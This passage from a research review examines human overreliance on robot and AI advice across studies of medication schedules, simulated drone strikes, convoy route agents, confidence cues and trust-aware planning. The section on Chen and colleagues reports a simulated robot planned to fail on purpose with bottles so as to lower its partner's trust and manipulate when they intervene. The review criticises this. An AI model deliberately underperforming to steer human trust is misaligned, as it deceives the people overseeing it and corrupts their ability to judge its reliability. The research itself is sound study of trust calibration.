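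None of this is good evidence about whether drivers rely too much on a displayed plan. To test that, researchers would need to show drivers a wrong plan, such as a lane change into an occupied lane, and measure whether they check the road themselves before the car moves. The display might even help, since a driver who sees a bad plan has a chance to stop it.

### When a robot's schedule contradicts a patient's memory

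People usually have far more time to respond to a mistake about medicine than to one on the road. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of someone who comes home from a mindfulness class and asks a healthcare robot to log it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 p.m. and time for the person's medication, but the person remembers that the right time is 5 p.m. Viewers imagined themselves in this person's place and chose when to take the medicine.

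The researchers made four versions of the video. In two, the robot only restated the time when the user questioned it. In the other two, which they call highly transparent, it explained where the time came from, mentioning an iPad and a family sharing account. The robot was also either businesslike or sociable, and the sociable one used greetings, gestures and expressions of empathy.

Of the 176 viewers, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 the remembered time. The other ten would not take the medicine or gave a different answer. In each of the four versions, most viewers chose the robot's time, and neither transparency nor sociability made a statistically significant difference. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions either.

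Of the 88 viewers who saw the less transparent robot, 61 (69 per cent) chose its time, compared with 52 of 88 (59 per cent) for the more transparent one. Given the size of the groups, the real effect of transparency could be anything from a slight increase to a drop of more than 20 percentage points, so the study does not rule out a difference.

The viewers' explanations suggest there may have been a real drop. The researchers asked them for the most likely reason for the disagreement and compared their answers with their choices. The table gives the four most common reasons.

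| Most likely reason | Viewers of the less transparent robot | Viewers of the more transparent robot | Share of those giving this reason who chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| Something was wrong with the robot | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| The clocks had changed | 13% | 6% | 63% |

The explanation led many viewers to suspect another person instead of blaming the user's memory. Viewers who blamed memory usually chose to obey the robot, and those who suspected another person usually chose to disobey it. If these reasons drove their choices, obedience should have fallen by about 15 points, which is reasonably close to the observed drop of 10. The explanation also mentioned a shared family account, which practically suggested that someone else had changed the schedule, so another kind of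 explanation might not have had the same effect.

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues interpret their results as a tendency towards overtrust. The figures support this best for the 28 people who suspected the robot or another person and still chose the robot's time. It is hard to tell whether the rest overtrusted the robot, because the story never reveals which time was right. A doctor could have changed the prescription, or the person could have forgotten the right time. It is often sensible to trust a robot's written schedule over a person's memory.

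Viewers also had less reason to defend the memory than a real patient would, because it belonged to a fictional character. The questionnaire did not offer the obvious option of checking, though a patient with an hour to spare could read the label or phone the pharmacy. In terms of the earlier rule, checking takes a few minutes, while the loss from a mistake depends on the drug. Many medicines do little harm if taken an hour early, but a wrong or double dose can be dangerous.

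A deliberate change to the schedule would be more worrying. The researchers point out that an abusive partner with access to the robot could alter a victim's treatment. The robot would accurately report the altered records, and a patient who thought of it as an impartial machine might not suspect that a person had changed them. Of the 35 viewers who thought somebody else had changed the information, 12 still chose the robot's time.

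### Advice on whether to fire

When a robot gives wrong advice about a military target, the person who follows it is usually not the one who dies. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied such decisions in a simulated drone mission. They warned participants that mistakes would kill innocent people, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In the story, any enemies who survived would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not safe either.

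In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

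The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it did not analyse them, and it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. The first experiment had 135 participants, mostly students, who worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second had 423 online participants.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
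|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decision to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first judgement in 62 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In those rounds, accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points respectively. Over the whole mission it fell by about half as much, because people nearly always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

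Whether it was unreasonable to give way depends on how good participants thought the robot was. Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability a and the robot's with probability q, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right when they disagree. The chance that it is the person is

a(1 − q) ÷ [a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q]

In the first experiment, a was about 0.72. A person who disagrees with a robot that guesses (q = 0.5) is right 72 per cent of the time and should keep their own choice. If the robot is right nine times in ten, the person is right in only 22 per cent of disagreements and should switch. Switching is the better choice whenever q is greater than a.

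Participants did not know either number. They were unsure of their answers, with confidence averaging about 55 out of 100, and online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). Given those beliefs, it made sense to change their answers. Their mistake was believing that the robot was good at the task, and nothing corrected that belief because they never learned who had been right.

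Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have guessed the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. That was a weak clue, because even a robot that was right nine times in ten would disagree with these participants in about four of 12 rounds on average, and in six or more rounds about one time in six.

People deferred to the robot selectively. They were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one, and those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it. They were also less likely to change their answer when they had first identified civilians, so the robot had more trouble persuading people to attack than persuading them not to. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which fits the explanation that people defer because they think the robot knows more.

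The robot's body made little difference. The physical robot had no more influence than its projection. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 68 per cent of cases with a talking humanoid, 69 per cent with a talking machine and 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed text. These differences are much smaller than that between the humanlike and plainer robots in the Merced evacuation study. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a machine looks suited to its task, and that a plain device with cameras looks well suited to classifying pictures.

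### What simulated strikes can and cannot show

The researchers say their task does not resemble how the military identifies targets. Real operators have training, colleagues and other sources of information, and they don't have to remember a symbol from a briefly shown photograph. The participants were students and members of the public, and even those who took the story seriously knew that nobody would die. The results therefore can't be used to predict how often a drone crew would defer to a machine. They do show that people who are unsure of their own judgement will often abandon it for advice that contains no information, even after they have committed to an answer.

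The study also shows only the harm that deference can do. Someone who always followed a robot that was right nine times in ten would do better than the participants did alone, and would kill fewer civilians. The danger is that people defer to a bad adviser as much as to a good one, and it is greatest where nobody finds out which they have. Holbrook and colleagues note that this can happen in war. If an army counts everyone its strikes kill as a combatant unless there is proof otherwise, its records will make bad advice look good.

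Many plans for military AI rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues mention a US Army project in which software picks out targets for a drone to destroy if a human operator agrees. Holbrook took up the subject after hearing about plans for drone swarms with a human "in the loop", according to UC Merced. An operator who tends to agree with the software adds less protection than one might expect, and a short time limit would probably reduce that protection further. Participants in the experiment could think for as long as they liked.

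Advice can also be about values instead of facts. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. In an imaginary war, the cadets could then spare soldiers or civilians, and the option with the fewest total deaths sacrificed all the civilians. They chose once alone, once after written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and once after advice to minimise civilian deaths.

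After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The proportions are almost equal, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had time to reconsider.

Unlike the question of whether a target is an enemy, this dilemma has no factually correct answer, so the cadets who changed their minds were not overrelying on the robot in the sense used for the drone mission. Few of them said they were just following the assistant, and several objected that a computer cannot judge right and wrong. But 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice. An officer who heard only the first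 recommendation would not have had that chance to reconsider.

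## What helps people follow a robot when it is right and refuse when it is wrong?

The best-supported remedy is to give a short reason with each suggestion. In a simulated convoy, people who saw an agent's reasons accepted 19 per cent of its wrong suggestions, compared with 54 per cent among people who saw no reasons. Both groups accepted more than 90 per cent of the right suggestions. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent also disclosed how old its information was. In a second experiment, reasons made no clear difference. In a task without a robot, showing a machine's confidence when a person was about to misjudge it also helped. The evidence for other remedies is weaker, and none of the trials described here combined a physical robot, real time pressure and a mixture of good and bad advice.

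### A test for remedies

A remedy for overreliance should reduce how often people follow a robot when it is wrong more than it reduces how often they follow it when it is right. Suppose robots guide 1,000 people in burning buildings and choose the right way for 900 of them. At first, 80 per cent of people follow, whether the robot is right or wrong. A sign saying that the robot can make mistakes lowers this to 40 per cent in both cases. A better warning, which appears mainly when the route is doubtful, lowers it to 75 per cent when the robot is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong.

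| | Follow a robot that is right (of 900) | Follow a robot that is wrong (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 720 | 80 |
| General warning | 360 | 40 |
| Better warning | 675 | 20 |

The general warning keeps 40 people off a bad route but also turns 360 away from a good one. It makes people distrust everything the robot does without helping them tell good routes from bad ones.

That can still be worthwhile if bad routes are deadly and good ones save little time. Let p be the probability that the guidance is wrong, L the loss from following wrong guidance and G the gain from following right guidance, both compared with what the person would have done alone. A remedy that lowers following by a when the robot is right and by b when it is wrong does more good than harm if

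b × p × L > a × (1 − p) × G

For the general warning, a and b are both 0.4 and p is 0.1, so L must be more than nine times G. For the better warning, L only has to be more than three quarters of G.

In some experiments, such as the one at the University of California, Merced, the robot's emergency guidance is always bad. These experiments can't show whether people would follow good guidance, so a change that only made people distrust the robot would look like an improvement.

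### Disclosing the plan, the reasons and the likely result

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of disclosure for intelligent machines, based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. At the first level, the machine shows its goal. At the second, it also gives its reasons. At the third, it adds what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and what remains uncertain. A guide robot at the third level might say that it is heading for the west exit because there is smoke near the east exit, and that it predicts a clear route but has no sensor on the last staircase.

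Each level gives a person more to check but takes longer to absorb, and a detailed account can make a bad plan look well considered.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the second level. Sixty people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes in all, six of them wrong. People could catch the errors by comparing each suggestion with map icons and with messages from a commander, who reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

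A third of the participants saw only the suggestion. Another third also saw the reason for it, such as a hazard on the current route. The rest saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In a second experiment with 60 new people, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed them.

| What the agent disclosed | First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted | First experiment: right suggestions rejected | Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted | Second experiment: right suggestions rejected |
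|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 54% | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| Suggestion and reason | 19% | 9% | 15% | 32% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 44% | 6% | 25% | 26% |

In the first experiment, showing people a reason cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by 35 percentage points. Rejections of right suggestions rose by two points, which could be due to chance. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

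Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. In their technical report, the researchers suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged complacency. In a 2017 conference paper, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues consider it more likely that people with the most information were overwhelmed. The workload ratings in the technical report fit this second explanation badly, because these people reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also answered more questions correctly about what was around the convoy. Perhaps they didn't know what to make of information that was four hours old.

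A designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong version. The people who saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave the agent the lowest average trust score, 54 out of 84. Those who also saw the age of the information gave it the highest, 62. *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) reports that clear explanations and consistent enforcement increase trust in robots with authority, but this finding is hard to interpret for the same reason. Higher trust is good if the robot enforces the right rule, but someone given a mistaken order may need to refuse it.

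In the second experiment, however, giving reasons had no significant effect, probably because people could already see on the map most of what the agent would have told them. They accepted few wrong suggestions but rejected about three in ten of the right ones.

The top row of the table shows the effect of the fuller map alone, since the agent gave neither group reasons. Per person, the map prevented 2.25 wrong acceptances and caused 2.9 wrong rejections. It was therefore an improvement only if accepting a wrong suggestion was at least 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Among people who saw reasons, that threshold was about 11 times. The two experiments were separate, so differences between their participants may have contributed. Even so, the effect looks much like that of the general warning in the invented example, because people with the fuller map refused more of both right and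 wrong suggestions.

Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided. A real fire would keep spreading while a person read the robot's reasons, so the best amount to disclose in a fire could well be smaller.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A robot can also say how confident it is in each suggestion, which can help people see which ones to doubt. An overall reliability figure doesn't help much, because a person told that the robot is right nine times in ten has the same reason to follow it every time. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) reports that McGuirl and Sarter compared the two approaches in 2006 and found that trust was better calibrated when the confidence information changed from case to case.

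A robot's stated confidence helps people decide whether to follow it only if that confidence is accurate. When the robot reports 80 per cent confidence, it should be right about eight times in ten. A guide robot whose map omits a locked door will have high confidence in a route through that door, just as a GPS device will in a route over a bridge that is no longer there.

People also stop noticing a display that is always there. In 2020, Okamura and Yamada found that participants kept relying too much on a machine even though an indicator of its reliability was always visible. An additional alert got them to change. Constant updates from a robot that talks would be tiresome as well as ineffective.

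Fukuchi and Yamada therefore wrote a program that decides when to show a confidence figure. It predicts r, the probability that a person will hand the next task to the AI, from what that person has seen and chosen so far. It then calculates the gap between r and q, the probability that the AI will succeed, once assuming the person sees the figure and once assuming they don't. If showing the figure would hardly narrow the gap, the program leaves it out.

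In one case, a participant had seen the AI fail three times in a row. The AI now had an 85 per cent chance of success, but the program predicted only a 35 per cent chance that the participant would use it. The program predicted that showing the confidence figure would raise this to 66 per cent, closer to the AI's chance of success, so it showed the figure. The participant used the AI, which was right.

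People had to read distorted letters in 60 images. For each image, they chose whether to type the letters themselves or let an AI do it, and the AI could read half of the images. The researchers compared 52 people who received selected confidence figures with 151 who had received them at random. They scored each person on how well their choices matched the AI's successes, so both overreliance and underreliance lowered the score. Scores fell as people in the random group received fewer figures, but hardly changed in the selective group.

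Many participants also learned without help which kinds of image the AI could read. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 mentioned visual features such as a blue background, and most of those 21 had identified the kinds correctly. Lee and See call this specificity, and it probably explains why the program could leave out many of the figures. A visitor who meets a guide robot only once has no chance to learn such a pattern.

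The program's target is also slightly wrong. It is designed to match the person's reliance to the AI's chance of success, but the best choice depends on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. Participants were right about 84 per cent of the images they read themselves. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of reading an image correctly, someone that good should never hand it over, yet the program would aim for a 60 per cent chance that they do. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that they left out human ability. Their trial also involved no robot and no danger, and the comparison group came from an earlier round of data collection.

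### Deciding before hearing the advice

Another idea is to have people choose for themselves before they learn what the robot recommends. Someone who has already looked for an exit can compare their choice with the robot's route and look again if the two differ. Someone who hasn't may never notice a reason to question the robot.

People decided first in both the card game with three robots and the simulated drone mission. They mostly kept their own choice in the card game but usually abandoned it in the drone mission. The card players could still see the cards, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of a photograph, so deciding first probably helps most when people can go back and check the evidence.

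Neither experiment included a group that heard the advice first, so they can't show how much the order matters. They also don't show whether choosing first makes people reject the robot's advice when it is right.

In an evacuation, the extra step takes time that people may not have. A hotel could avoid this delay by asking guests to find the nearest exit when they arrive. If a robot later led them past it, they would at least know. A virtual reality study could easily test this by having half of the participants point out an exit during the calm tour.

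### Planning around a person's trust

The remedies so far change what people know, but a robot can instead adapt its actions to its estimate of how much its partner trusts it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot to clear a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, its partner could let it continue or move the object themselves.

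| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person thinks the robot will succeed with the glass with probability s. Letting it try is then worth 3s − 9(1 − s), or 12s − 9 points, so it makes sense to step in whenever s is below 0.75. In the model, people follow this reasoning imperfectly. The chance that they let the robot try is

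1 ÷ (1 + e^−(12s − 9))

which gives 5 per cent when s is 0.5, 50 per cent when it is 0.75 and 86 per cent when it is 0.9.

Trust, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, determines s. It rises after the robot succeeds and falls after it fails, and it falls more steeply when trust was high. The researchers estimated how much trust changes using ratings that 222 online participants gave after every object. The robot doesn't see ratings during a task, so it infers trust from whether its partner steps in, much as the robot in the table-turning task inferred adaptability. Including trust made the model only slightly better at predicting when people would step in, even though it gave the model more adjustable parameters.

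In the main experiments, the robot never failed. A robot that did not account for trust reached for the glass first because it was worth the most points, and many people stopped it. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, where a mistake carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. People stepped in to save the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31 per cent among 201 online participants and by 71 per cent among 20 people working beside a real robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

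This is good evidence that a robot can overcome unwarranted distrust by showing what it can do when little is at stake. It is not evidence about overreliance, because letting the robot continue was always the right choice. A robot that would drop the glass could earn the same trust by handling the bottles well.

Chen and colleagues examined that danger in a computer simulation in which the robot drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. In the best plan for the team, the robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower that trust, then reaches for the glass, expecting the person to stop it.

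A second simulated robot was designed to maximise trust. It went for the glass at the start, when people were most likely to intervene and a failure would reduce their trust the least. Over 10,000 runs it averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's score. Maximising trust is the wrong goal because trust is useful only where the robot deserves it. The difference was small, however, and the comparison involved no real people.

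Failing on purpose is also a crude way to correct trust. The model treats trust as one number, so a dropped bottle lowers confidence in everything the robot does, including tasks it does well. People who found out that the failures were deliberate might reasonably stop trusting anything it did. Chen and colleagues gave their robot this strategy partly because the arm could not speak. A robot that can state its intentions could instead say that it will probably drop the glass.

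In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot as it took objects, some of them behind obstacles, from grocery shelves. The robot could try to take an object by itself or ask the supervisor to operate its arm. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failed attempt lost 4, a request for help earned 1, and an interruption by the supervisor earned none.

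If the robot succeeds with probability q and the supervisor interrupts with probability i, an attempt is worth (1 − i)(7q − 4) points on average, while asking for help is worth 1 point. If the supervisor never interrupts, the robot should ask for help when q is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the supervisor interrupts 60 per cent of the time, a robot that would succeed nine times in ten still does slightly better to ask, because an attempt is worth 0.92 points. The full program also accounts for how each choice will affect later trust.

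A robot that considered people's trust when planning performed better than one that ignored it. The researchers' estimates also suggest that a robot can increase people's trust by asking for help with difficult objects. This fits Cameron and colleagues' earlier finding that people liked a robot more when it admitted a limitation.

When a robot asks for help, the person doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, which is a large advantage over warnings and explanations. But the robot must recognise when a task is beyond it, and that is easier when an obstacle blocks a shelf than when its own map contains an error. People who get used to these requests may also take their absence as proof that nothing is wrong, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did when their alarm stayed silent.

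### Making robots less humanlike

In the Merced study, more people followed a humanlike robot into danger than a plainer one. This is only half the evidence the test requires for recommending plain guide robots, because the experiment doesn't show how appearance affects people when the robot is right. If a plain appearance also makes 20 per cent fewer people follow a robot that is right, it works like the general warning. In the drone experiment, the machine's form hardly affected how often people changed their answers, so the recommendation may not apply to advice about pictures or data.

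A robot's friendly manner can raise trust without improving people's work. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small mobile robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation, and the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the first version more, but their answers were not reliably more accurate. In the second puzzle, the robot didn't have the solution and couldn't see the clues. The study was a small pilot, and dropouts and scheduling prevented the researchers from fully randomising which version each person used.

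An expressive manner may also backfire once a robot makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), using the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Pepper said the same things to all of them, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men and stayed still with the rest.

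Each man had three rounds with the robot. In each round, they chatted for four minutes, and then he chose the most useful of three objects for surviving on a desert island. The robot argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing the robot's critique. The robot's arguments made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

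The robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half in the third round, and their trust in both versions dropped sharply. When the expressive robot made mistakes, a forehead sensor detected more activity in brain regions associated with reasoning about other people. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, also rose. The higher these levels were during the expressive robot's errors, the less the men trusted it and took its advice, so the researchers interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance in this setting.

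Ayaz and colleagues, who include the lead researchers, write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. Drexel University's claim that a charming robot "pays a steeper price" for its mistakes therefore has more support from the brain activity than from the behaviour described. The chain linking brain activity to a hormone, then to trust and decisions, comes from an exploratory analysis. The errors also came last in the main design, when the men may have been tired of the robot. A check with a different order gave a little support for the same pattern.

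The men followed the robot less when its arguments were bad, as people should. But the robot's bad arguments came with bad manners, so the study can't show which of them mattered, or whether the men would have listened to a good argument afterwards.

### Why suspicion did not stop people in the evacuations

The results of the Pepper study and the evacuation experiments seem to conflict. Pepper lost more than half its influence when it made errors, while most people at Merced and Georgia Tech followed a guide robot, many of them after seeing it get lost. The Merced experiment didn't test a faultless robot for comparison, but that can't explain the conflict. If the two wrong turns had cut following by more than half, to the 59 per cent observed, more than 118 per cent of people would have followed a faultless robot, which is impossible.

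The timing of the errors is a better explanation. Pepper's faults were in the advice the men were judging at that moment. The same was true of the directions to the dark room at Georgia Tech, which most people did not follow. In the main evacuation experiments, the guide robots got lost first and gave their emergency advice later, in a new situation.

The men with Pepper had also chosen an object or a ranking before the robot disagreed, so they could ignore it by keeping their choice. Someone who ignores a robot during an evacuation has to leave it and find another way out, usually in a hurry. And the men could judge an argument about survival gear from what they already knew, while visitors to an unfamiliar building may think the robot knows the layout better than they do.

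These differences overlap, so the existing experiments can't separate their effects. The Pepper study also included only men, and they had nothing at stake. The results are compatible if errors make people suspicious but suspicion changes their behaviour mainly when they have an alternative ready. In that case, making a robot less likeable would improve safety in a fire less than making exit signs easier to see.

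### Giving up on a good machine

Too little trust also causes problems. In Chen and colleagues' game, each needless rescue of the wine glass lost the team three points, and in Wright and colleagues' second experiment people rejected nearly a third of the agent's good suggestions. In Fukuchi and Yamada's study, just before the successful choice described above, the AI could have read the second image after the three failures, but the same participant typed the letters instead. The program failed to detect this lack of trust because it predicted a 96 per cent chance that the participant would use the AI.

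In earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, Desai and colleagues found that failures early in a task reduced trust far more than later ones. People may therefore stop using a robot that fails early, even if it could have served them well for years.

Designers often have robots apologise after a failure to limit the loss of trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks in one and counted bricks in the other. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust fell sharply after the failure, and the apology restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task.

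Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is fairly reassuring, because an apology is evidence of politeness, not competence. But, as in the simulated office evacuation, an apology can win back trust whether or not the robot has fixed the fault.

A message that tells people what went wrong and where the fault still applies would be more useful than an apology or a deliberately dropped bottle, neither of which shows people where to doubt the robot and where to follow it. If a robot explains that it got lost because its map of the east wing is out of date, people have a reason to doubt it there and to keep following it elsewhere.

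### Ranking the remedies

Remedies appear higher in the table if researchers measured what people did with both good and bad advice than if they only modelled people's behaviour or tested only one kind of advice.

| Remedy | Main result | Physical robot? | Time pressure? | Both good and bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short reason for each suggestion (Wright and colleagues) | Wrong suggestions accepted fell from 54% to 19%, but no clear effect in a second experiment | No | Little | Yes |
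| Confidence shown selectively (Fukuchi and Yamada) | Fewer cues without worse decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Asking for help with hard tasks (Mangalindan and colleagues) | Better team performance than when ignoring trust | No, simulated | Little | Yes |
| Starting with easy tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 71% fewer interventions on the glass | Yes, with 20 people | Little | Only good performance |
| A less humanlike robot (Merced) | 49% followed into danger, against 69% | No, virtual reality | Yes | Only bad guidance |
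| Deliberate failures to lower trust (Chen and colleagues) | −1.36 points, against −1.65 | No, and no people | No | Only in a model |
| Deciding before hearing advice | No direct comparison | – | – | – |

Short reasons rank only narrowly above asking for help. They come first because they had a large effect on people who were supervising vehicles while doing other work, which is closer to working with a robot than reading letters on a screen is. Asking for help might rank first for robots that can reliably recognise a hard task. For a guide robot with a faulty map, a reason that people can check against what they see is probably safer, if it is short enough to take in while walking.
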